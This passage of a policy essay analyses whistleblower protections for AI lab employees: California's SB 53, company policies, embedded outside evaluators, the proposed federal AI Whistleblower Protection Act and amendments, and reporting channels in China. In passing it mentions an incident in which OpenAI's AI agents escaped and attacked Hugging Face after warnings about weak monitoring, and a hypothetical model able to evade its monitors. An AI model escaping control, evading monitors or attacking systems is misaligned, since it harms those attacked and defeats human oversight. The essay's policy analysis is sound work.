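Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law is right to exclude private recipients, writing in comments quoted by Nolan that disclosure to outside safety organizations "probably shouldn't be" protected. He and Arnold explain in their article that such limits reflect a worry that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors.

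His view is persuasive for groups that an employee chooses alone, since nobody has checked whether they can keep a secret. It is less persuasive for an evaluator that the company has already given access and bound to confidentiality. METR has the technical expertise to judge a warning about a model's reasoning, which the attorney general's office may lack. A law could protect disclosures to evaluators on an approved list without protecting messages to every safety researcher.

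### What the labs promise their own staff

A company can offer more than the law requires. It could accept reports about dangers below SB 53's threshold, for example, or let contractors use its hotline. But outsiders can judge these promises only if the company publishes its policy.

In the summer of 2025, five of the six companies targeted in a campaign by the whistleblower nonprofit AIWI had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*. The appeal cites that year's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which found no public policy at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more.

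| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can staff report? | Any good-faith concern that its technology could harm people or society | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No published policy by late January 2026 |
| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes, through a hotline | Yes, under a promise made in 2024 | Not public |
| Who investigates? | Compliance staff, who may inform a board committee | The officer responsible for the policy; the board handles complaints about that officer | Not public |
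| Does it protect outside reports? | Yes to authorities; no to the media, except where the law requires it | No known promise to protect disclosure of secrets beyond what the law requires | Not public |

OpenAI's policy is broader than Anthropic's, and The Information agreed when it compared them. A researcher who thinks a planned product could harm lonely teenagers could raise that concern under OpenAI's policy even if no rule forbids the product. Anthropic's published policy would cover the same concern only if it involved a breach of the company's safety commitments, although staff may have other internal channels.

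Both companies' policies are weakest on independence. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Neither company is known to guarantee an outside investigation.

Publishing a policy also does not show that it works. AIWI's ratings measure how open a company is about its system, not whether the system protects anyone. When AIWI launched its campaign, none of the major AI companies published the number or outcomes of the reports they received.

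Staff surveys could fill part of this gap, but the evidence so far is thin. Gantt cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and other labs worried about their employers' approach to AI, but he does not say how many people responded. The survey also measured worry about AI, not trust in a reporting channel.

AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, it recruits through verified routes and asks trivial questions that only their employees should be able to answer. Even with 100 randomly chosen respondents, a finding that half distrust their company's hotline would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Because respondents will be volunteers, the results may also be skewed, as employees with a grievance may be more likely to take part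 and frightened ones may stay away.

### Evaluators inside the labs and the White House accord

In the autumn of 2026, two labs gave outside evaluators a longer-term place inside the company. Anthropic gave six METR evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI systems or study how they work. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

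These arrangements could make some whistleblowing unnecessary, because an evaluator who sees a bad test result does not need an employee to leak it. They could also give staff someone independent to talk to. But neither company is known to have given employees a right to take concerns to the evaluators without permission. SB 53 does not protect a disclosure just because it was made to an evaluator, and it does not protect the evaluators from retaliation. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while a lab can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator it dislikes.

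The White House accord is weaker still. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. According to Duball, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. He mentions no protection for employees who report problems, and the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments.

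The accord might still help a whistleblower indirectly. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company publicly claimed to have the controls it promised at the White House, an employee who knew it had never built them could report the false claim to California's attorney general. Section 1102.5 would protect that report even if the employee had no safety role.

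## The proposed federal protections for AI whistleblowers

Under SB 53, an engineer in San Francisco who warns the government about a lawful but dangerous model is protected only if the danger is catastrophic. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, would cover many smaller dangers and apply in every state. The sponsors argue that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from going to the federal government, including Congress (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

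### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect whistleblowers who report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

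Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies at OpenAI would have fit the first definition well. The Hugging Face break-in fits it less well, because OpenAI's agents escaped but nobody stole a model. The two employees who warned OpenAI executives about weak monitoring would probably have had to show an AI violation.

The AWPA's danger standard has no minimum number of casualties. Federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. SB 53 probably leaves out the hypothetical lab whose model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, but the AWPA's standard would probably cover it as a danger to national security.

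But that lab did respond to the danger, by adding safeguards that its staff thought users could easily bypass. An employee would need to reasonably believe both that the model was dangerous and that this response was inadequate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They wrote the paper for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a policy research group. They expect courts to take years to settle what the phrase means, and warn that a company could present any fix, even a cosmetic one, as an appropriate response.

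The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so the claim that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response is a slight overstatement. Still, an engineer who knows a great deal about a model's flaw may know nothing about what executives are doing to fix it.

The phrase also creates a timing problem. Suppose an engineer emails her manager on Monday about a dangerous flaw that nobody else has noticed, and the company fires her on Tuesday. Read literally, the bill may not protect her, because the company had not yet failed to respond when she wrote. If the company had ignored her for a month and fired her after a second email, she would have a better claim. A judge might interpret the bill differently to avoid this odd result, but she could not count on that.

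Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the phrase and would delete it. But safety testers find dangers all the time and their employers usually fix them, so without the phrase almost every test report could count as whistleblowing. Deleting it is probably still right, because a company could defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the tester anyway.

The bill also covers breaches of law only when the law is federal, but state laws impose the most specific duties on frontier developers. An employee who reported that a lab had ignored its safety framework under SB 53 would have to rely on California law, or show that the breach created a danger in order to qualify under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws.

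The bill would cover far more companies and AI systems than SB 53 does. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines AI loosely enough to include most machine learning, with an exception for common products such as word processors. A hospital worker who reported a dangerous diagnostic model could qualify for protection.

### Who could report, and to whom

The AWPA covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It forbids retaliation in the terms of both employment and "post-employment", so a lab could not lawfully exclude a former engineer from a share sale for writing to a senator.

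The bill leaves out many outside evaluators. A METR researcher who found that a lab had misreported a test would have no claim against the lab, even if it cut off the researcher's access in response, because the researcher works for METR. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. The gap could soon affect more people. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

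A worker could report to:

- the US attorney general or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem.

The bill also protects people who testify in or assist official investigations. It does not say that an agency must be federal, so a court might already count California's attorney general as a recipient of protected reports. Gitau and colleagues propose naming state officials to remove the doubt. The bill also might not cover reports to directors, such as the memo Aschenbrenner sent to board members. A colleague who receives a report must be "working for the employer", and an outside director might not count.

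The press and outside evaluators are not on the list. So if Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shared information with an outside safety group, the AWPA would not have protected them for doing so. It could have protected any warnings they gave their managers, even warnings that did not predict a catastrophe.

Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed, when a danger is imminent and serious, or when an employee reasonably believes that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. They exclude classified information and acknowledge that protecting direct disclosures to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The futility condition is the most open to dispute, because an employee who distrusts her managers could invoke it before reporting to anyone. A court could at least examine whether her belief was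 reasonable.

### From a complaint to a lawsuit

A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill uses the procedures of the whistleblower law for airline workers, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer much as SB 53 does.

If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. The bill gives people several years to sue, but the aviation procedures allow only 90 days to file the original complaint, so someone who first spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim.

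A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. The department or the court could also order any other appropriate remedy.

Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a way to protect workers while their cases continue. The bill already partly does this, because the aviation procedures require the Labor Department to order reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause, before any full hearing. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these early orders, so clearer wording would help.

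### Whether the damages would cover lost equity

A hypothetical engineer earns $400,000 a year at a lab, which fires her for making a protected report. She spends 15 months out of work and loses $500,000 in pay. The bill would award her double that amount, or $1 million. The lab also cancels $2 million of her vested equity, so her total loss is $2.5 million.

Whether she is better off financially depends on how a court treats the equity. The figures below leave out interest, tax and legal fees, and the last column assumes she knows the lab will retaliate.

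| Treatment of the $2 million in equity | Total award | Difference from her loss | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court ignores it | $1 million | $1.5 million short | She cannot break even |
| The court adds it as compensatory damages | $3 million | $0.5 million ahead | 83% |
| The court counts it as back pay and doubles it | $5 million | $2.5 million ahead | 50% |

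The bill does not mention equity, but the second treatment seems most likely. She had already earned the units, so a court could award their value as damages or order the lab to restore them. Even then, reporting would make financial sense only if she were very confident of winning.

Unvested equity is harder to recover. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows recovery but note that courts have called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not wages. That ruling does not bind a federal court interpreting the AWPA, but a lab's lawyers would cite it.

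The amount a whistleblower could recover depends heavily on whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay would lose about $696,000 over 15 months. Double back pay would be $1.39 million if it included equity, but between $600,000 and $780,000 if it covered only cash. Gitau and colleagues propose defining back pay to include equity.

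Back pay also shrinks when a worker quickly finds another job, because courts normally subtract what she earns there. AI researchers are in high demand, so some whistleblowers might have very little lost pay to double. Nearly all their financial risk would be in their equity.

### What the ban on waivers would change

No contract or company policy could take away a worker's rights under the AWPA, and no employer could force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. The waiver of retaliation claims and the arbitration clause in OpenAI's old exit papers would therefore not have blocked an AWPA claim.

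But the ban protects only the rights the bill creates. A promise not to criticize a company in a newspaper would remain as enforceable as it is now, because the bill gives nobody a right to speak to newspapers.

Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for federal protection with the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, but the AWPA would probably not have removed the threat he faced. The bill forbids employers from punishing people for reporting to the government or to someone inside the company, whereas OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity because he had not signed an exit agreement.

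The ban also helps only after someone comes forward. A worker who wrongly believes her contract forbids her to contact a regulator may never learn otherwise. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, that would make it unlawful to impose or threaten to enforce an agreement that people could reasonably read as banning protected reports. Such a rule would address the sponsors' complaint about restrictive contracts more directly than the bill does. To protect people in Kokotajlo's position, Congress would probably also have to protect some public disclosures or forbid companies from cancelling vested equity.

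### A cheap source of information with no obvious reader

The AWPA would place little burden on a law-abiding lab. It would not require the lab to test a model, apply for a license or file a report, and the lab would pay damages only if it retaliated. Gitau and colleagues present protection for public disclosures as a substitute for heavier rules, because companies could innovate freely while insiders warned of any risks that appeared. The same reasoning applies to protection for reports to the government.

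If one of the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face break-in had also written to a federal agency that spring, officials could have questioned the company before the AI agents attacked anyone. But the AWPA would not have given any agency the authority to make OpenAI change how it tested a lawful model.

The bill also would not create an office to receive reports. An engineer with evidence about a model's ability to evade its monitors would have to choose among agencies and 535 members of Congress, most of whom have no technical staff able to judge the evidence. Beri and Baker conducted their 30 case studies to inform the design of a dedicated AI whistleblower office. Such an office could store secret documents safely, stay in contact with workers who want to remain anonymous, and employ people who understand tests of AI models. The EU's AI Office already runs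 a channel for AI whistleblowers. A US office would need enough staff to avoid a backlog like the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would partly solve the problem by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The most ambitious, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. This kind of regulator would count as a recipient under the AWPA and could act on what an employee told it. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

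The AWPA does not offer rewards either, even for a warning that prevents a disaster. Double back pay would go only to people who lost income through retaliation and won their cases. Rewards have increased reporting in some settings and reduced it in others, so leaving them out is defensible. But without them, an employee with a large stake in a lab has almost no financial reason to report a problem, and a strong one to stay quiet.

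Gitau and colleagues suggest that early vesting of a whistleblower's remaining equity could work somewhat like the commission's rewards. This would suit the way labs pay their staff, but it would also tie the whistleblower's payment to the value of the company she reported, which could fall if her warning proved right.

### Trade secrets and weak claims

Many of the recorded objections to broad protection come from the debate over SB 53, where defenders of the narrower final version worried about abuse and trade secrets. Both concerns also apply to the AWPA, which covers far more people than SB 53 does.

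The list of recipients limits the danger to trade secrets, since an employee could not use the bill to justify giving a model's design to a rival. Still, any member of Congress can be a recipient, and the bill sets no rules for how congressional offices should handle secret material. Employees of publicly traded companies have been able to report securities fraud to members of Congress since 2002, but a stolen AI design could be worth more to a foreign government than most evidence of fraud.

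Trade secret law could also leave some whistleblowers unprotected, because the AWPA covers only a "lawful act". The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose trade secrets only when they are reporting suspected lawbreaking, but the most important warnings under the AWPA may concern dangers that no law prohibits. If an employee handed over secret test results to report such a danger, a lab could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could prevent this dispute by extending the trade secrets protection to every report the AWPA covers.

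Weak claims are a reasonable worry because workers who expect to be fired might hurry to report a danger first. The Labor Department would screen out some of these claims. It dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to the senators who wrote that law's protections (cited in Gitau et al.). The senators saw those dismissals as a failure, because the department had rejected many people only for working at a private subsidiary of a public company. Workers would risk little by filing a frivolous complaint, since the aviation procedures cap what they might owe toward the employer's legal fees at $1,000.

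One of the proposed amendments would make weak claims harder to screen out. Gitau and colleagues would have courts presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California employment law already does. The company could rebut the presumption. This would help an office worker who makes one complaint in ten years and loses her job a month later. But a safety tester might report dangers every week, so the presumption could cover almost any dismissal of a tester, whatever the reason.

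### Penalties and visas

The AWPA would make a company compensate a whistleblower it retaliated against, but would not fine the company. Gitau and colleagues propose civil penalties of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Individuals would face penalties of up to $10,000. A penalty linked to revenue would deter a large lab far more than SB 53's $10,000 maximum.

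The proposal would also punish knowing and willful retaliation with up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the retaliation involves violence or the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Many AI safety warnings would concern that kind of danger, so a manager could face the longer sentence in an ordinary case. The threat of prison might make managers think harder before firing a critic, but it might also make them afraid to fire a safety researcher for real misconduct.

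Gitau and colleagues also propose protections for workers on visas. Many researchers at US labs are foreigners who need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Dismissal can force them to move their families and lose years of progress toward permanent residence, and a court award two years later would not undo that. The proposal would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation if it came in response to a protected report. A worker with credible evidence could then receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continued.

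The remaining proposals would protect people who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal.

### The defense amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. Congress normally passes a defense bill every year, so the amendment seemed more likely to pass than a stand-alone bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors, but the AWPA already covers them.

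The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft law from the same month, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues rate the AWPA as the strongest of the three and call its protection for reports of dangers that break no law its defining feature. They credit all three with a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration, though they praise the Great American AI Act only "to an extent".

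| | AWPA | Amendment 6115 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Stand-alone bill | Addition to the defense bill | Wide-ranging AI law |
| Whistleblower protection | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and poorly handled dangers | Nearly identical to the AWPA | Separate provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker |
| State AI laws | No clause overrides them | No known clause overrides them | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
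| Known progress by early December 2026 | In a Senate committee | No Senate vote | No vote |

Some whistleblowers could lose more than they gain under the draft because of how it treats state law. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would suspend state laws specifically regulating AI model development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as consumer protection laws.

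California's general whistleblower statute would probably survive. But if SB 53's duties no longer applied, a lab that skipped a promised safety test might not be breaking any law, and an engineer who reported it would then have no violation to report under the statute. The draft would create some federal duties, including one to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The engineer's protection would depend on whether those duties covered the skipped test. In December 2025 a coalition of whistleblower groups had written to Congress to support the AWPA and oppose federal preemption (the overriding of state law).

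### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The Senate sent the AWPA to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, according to the bill's official record (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had urged the committee's chair to back the bill. More than a year after the bill was introduced, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action and only one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members. That suggests the bill was a low priority for the committee, but members who have not cosponsored it do not necessarily oppose it. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, is before the House.

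Amendment 6115 stalled along with the defense bill, so its failure is not evidence of how senators viewed AI whistleblowers. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in July because they objected to President Trump's war in Iran. The vote to take up the bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. BillTrack50 records that the Senate withdrew the motion to consider it on July 23.

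The House had passed its own defense bill by 216 to 212 the day before. In September, POGO, a government watchdog group, wrote that the two chambers might negotiate a final version using only the Senate committee's text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that text with the House bill in mid-October. Negotiators could add the whistleblower protections themselves, but no published version of the defense bill is known to include them.

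The Great American AI Act appears to have lost ground. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The Great American AI Act was not among them, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Their summary mentions no whistleblower protections in these bills.

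If Congress does not pass the AWPA before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and someone would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then take control of Congress, but this need not end the bill's chances because it has sponsors from both parties.

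## Whether comparable channels exist in China

Congress has not passed the AWPA, but a lab employee in San Francisco can still call a reporter, sign an open letter or resign in public. China's government invites insiders to report their employers and sometimes pays them for it, but Chinese employees mostly lack a safe way to criticize a company through channels that the state does not control.

### Reports to the state

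In a 2019 guideline on supervising businesses (*国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见*), China's State Council told officials to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants. It called for large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or "major hidden risks". A hidden risk need not be illegal, so on paper the guideline covers more than the US laws that protect only reports of lawbreaking. But it only instructs officials, so a dismissed engineer could not sue under it.

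Market regulators have since begun paying people who report major violations, such as those involving unsafe food, drugs or industrial products, according to DLA Piper's *China's whistleblowing regulations in the spotlight* (2022). Someone who supplies direct evidence of a particularly serious violation receives 5% of the resulting fines and confiscated funds. Lesser reports earn 3% or 1%. The maximum reward is 1 million yuan, or about $148,000.

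Insiders can receive more than other informants, and the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation doubles their reward. If a company in Shanghai paid a fine of 8 million yuan, an outsider in the top tier would get 400,000 yuan and an employee would get 800,000. Rewards are capped at 1 million yuan, so a fine above 10 million yuan would not increase the employee's reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of large penalties, with no fixed maximum.

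Similar schemes now cover much of the economy. The law firm CMS notes that regulators introduced rewards in May 2025 for insiders who report problems with drugs and medical devices. Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026) reports the same ceiling for tips about financial markets. *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp* (Yonnex Li, 2026) reports that Beijing's market regulator proposed rewards in July 2026 for tips about food delivery and e-commerce platforms. No known scheme covers warnings about dangerous AI models.

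Market regulators must keep reports confidential and tell the informant the result within 15 business days of finishing an investigation. Informants who deliberately fabricate facts can face criminal charges. An honest mistake should not count as fabrication, but the threat of prosecution might still deter an engineer whose evidence is technical and uncertain.

Staff at AI companies also have few specific legal duties that they could report their employer for breaching. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) give users the right to report violations to the authorities and require companies to handle complaints from the public, but don't mention employees. They also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so an engineer who sees a dangerous model in internal testing may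 have no breach of these rules to report. American engineers often face the same problem.

Chinese law requires internal whistleblower systems at listed companies and centrally controlled state-owned enterprises, according to CMS. An unlisted private lab falls outside both groups. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In its code of ethics, Alibaba does promise not to retaliate against employees who report violations to its compliance officer.

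### Secrets, press licences and unions

An employee who takes a concern outside official channels faces legal risks. Chinese criminal law punishes serious trade secret violations with up to ten years in prison, and a confidential test result could qualify as a trade secret. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also covers some scientific and technological information. A lab that works for the government may therefore hold test results that its staff cannot legally show to anyone without clearance.

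US law punishes the theft of trade secrets too, but an American employee can go to a newspaper that needs no government permission to publish. Chinese newspapers need a licence and an official sponsor. Online news services also need a permit, and the rules bar private investors from original news gathering. In practice, business and technology reporters have more freedom than political reporters, though censors can order any outlet to remove a story.

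Workers in China cannot legally form an independent union. Every union must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, and a higher-level union must approve each new branch. In 2018, when workers at Jasic Technology in Shenzhen tried to organize their own branch, police detained several of them and later some of the students who supported them. Staff at a Chinese lab could sign a joint letter, but no independent organization could negotiate for them or defend them afterwards.

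### Reports to the press

Insiders do talk to Chinese reporters. In July 2024 the Beijing News, a newspaper under the city's Communist Party committee, revealed that tanker trucks were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. The central government then launched a national investigation. Trivium China (2024), a research firm, reports that the market regulator finalized new rewards for insiders who report food-safety problems just after the investigation closed. In Trivium's view, the government wants whistleblowers to go directly to local regulators instead of the press.

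The State Council's 2019 guideline fits that reading. In it, the Council calls for more "supervision by public opinion", a term for critical reporting within limits the party sets, and urges officials to keep exposing typical cases to frighten offenders. The press can help the state discipline companies, but only as far as the state allows.

Chinese business outlets also publish unwelcome news about AI companies. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology coverage, lists a July 2025 report by the business site 36Kr that the startup Manus was closing its operations in China and cutting 80% of its Chinese staff. The government later forced Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus. Officials were worried about losing technology and talent, and there is no sign that the report on job cuts influenced them.

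The clearest AI case involves Huawei, which released the weights of a model called Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. On July 4, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis claiming that the model closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to The Decoder, the similarities were especially strong in the distribution of the models' attention parameters, which control how a model relates different parts of a text. A model that starts as a copy may keep such patterns through further training, but similar designs might also produce similar patterns, so the analysis alone could not prove copying.

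Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

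A self-described member of the Pangu team then posted a long anonymous account on GitHub, a US-owned website where programmers share code. The author alleged that colleagues had repackaged rivals' models and presented them as Huawei's own. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity. According to ETO's digest, the trade publication EE Times China covered the allegation on July 7, so Chinese readers could learn of it without visiting a foreign website.

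HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub within days, though the Internet Archive kept a copy. It is unclear who removed it. The employee's account appears to have stayed up longer. Huawei is not known to have changed a policy or a model in response, so the case reached level 2 on the outcome scale. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) placed the dispute in a wider debate over ownership in open-source AI. The allegation embarrassed one of China's most important technology companies, but it concerned copying and credit, and neither anonymous source claimed that the model was dangerous.

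### The protest against 72-hour weeks

In March 2019 Chinese programmers started a protest page called 996.ICU on GitHub. The name meant that someone who worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, would end up in intensive care. That schedule is 72 hours a week, while Chinese labor law set a standard limit of 44 hours a week and allowed at most 36 hours of overtime a month.

The protesters chose GitHub partly because Chinese companies depend on it for their work. A worker named Zhang told Quartz that technology companies or the government would be more likely to control a protest on the Chinese platforms Weibo or WeChat. WJCT's *GitHub Has Become A Haven For China's Censored Internet Users* explains that blocking all of GitHub would hurt Chinese developers. Anonymous workers soon posted about their hours at nearly 90 companies.

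Web browsers made by Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies blocked the page. Some showed a warning that it contained "illegal or malicious information", according to *The 996.ICU Movement in China*, which also describes public anger at the blocks and at executives who defended long hours. The state's response was mixed. The World of Chinese (2019) noted that a People's Daily editorial had sympathized with the workers. Jason Li (2019), in *How Chinese tech workers are organizing the online #996 labor movement*, concluded that companies, government newspapers and executives had together limited and steered the protest without stifling it.

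The page stayed on GitHub for years. In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labor ministry published ten model cases on overtime and stated that the 996 schedule was illegal. The protest had helped make the schedule a national issue, but the statement came more than two years later. By then the deaths of young technology workers had renewed public anger, and the government was conducting a wider campaign against large technology companies. The statement restated existing legal limits, and long hours remained common. The protest therefore probably contributed to official action without being its main cause.

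### Open letters and resignations over AI safety

No employee at a Chinese lab is publicly known to have leaked evidence, organized a letter like *A Right to Warn* or resigned in public over catastrophic AI risk. The Future of Life Institute found no record of whistleblower incidents, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or internal leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. It found none at the French company Mistral either, so the lack of recorded incidents does not by itself indicate repression.

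Fear of punishment is one plausible reason for the silence. In 2021 a female Alibaba employee said in a post that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and that the company had ignored her when she complained internally. The post spread through Alibaba's internal network and Chinese social media. Under public pressure, the company fired the manager and its chief executive called the incident "shameful", but Alibaba also dismissed the woman and ten employees who had publicized the case internally.

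But Chinese labs may also have fewer staff who work full-time on extreme risks, and some who do may prefer to approach officials privately. People in China do discuss AI's risks publicly. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society and warned of mass job losses. Leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, have signed international statements about catastrophic risk. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* show that by September 2026 China's AI regulator had also flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

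A researcher can therefore say in public that AI is dangerous, but accusing a particular lab of hiding a bad test result, or the government of ignoring one, would be much riskier.

### Limits on leaving the country

Travel restrictions make it harder to speak from abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before traveling overseas (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

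By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a later Bloomberg report, says officials had begun telling AI specialists about the wider limits. That month China also enacted rules that let authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving the country in some circumstances, according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026).

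The reports describe the restrictions as a way to keep technology and talent in China and don't mention safety critics, but the restrictions could silence critics anyway. Coxon could leave the industry and explain why without anyone's permission, whereas a researcher in China who wanted to resign, move abroad and speak freely would need approval to move. Preventing a family from travelling also gives the authorities leverage over a relative who has already left.

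### Whether the contrast favors US labs

Independent channels are most valuable when the government would rather not hear a warning. Caitlin Kalinowski could resign from OpenAI over its agreement with the Pentagon and say so publicly. Alibaba and Z.ai deny US allegations that they have ties to China's military, but no employee could safely contradict those denials in public. A system that relies on reports to the state also fails if the official who receives a report suppresses it. In December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a new virus, and police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. The authorities withdrew the reprimand only after he died of COVID-19.

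Still, the public can know about a danger without being able to control it. OpenAI's executives had received security warnings, but the press revealed them only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Chinese regulators can act without waiting for a scandal. Under the 2023 measures, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion must carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and regulators can suspend a service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. US federal law gives no agency comparable power over chatbots. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

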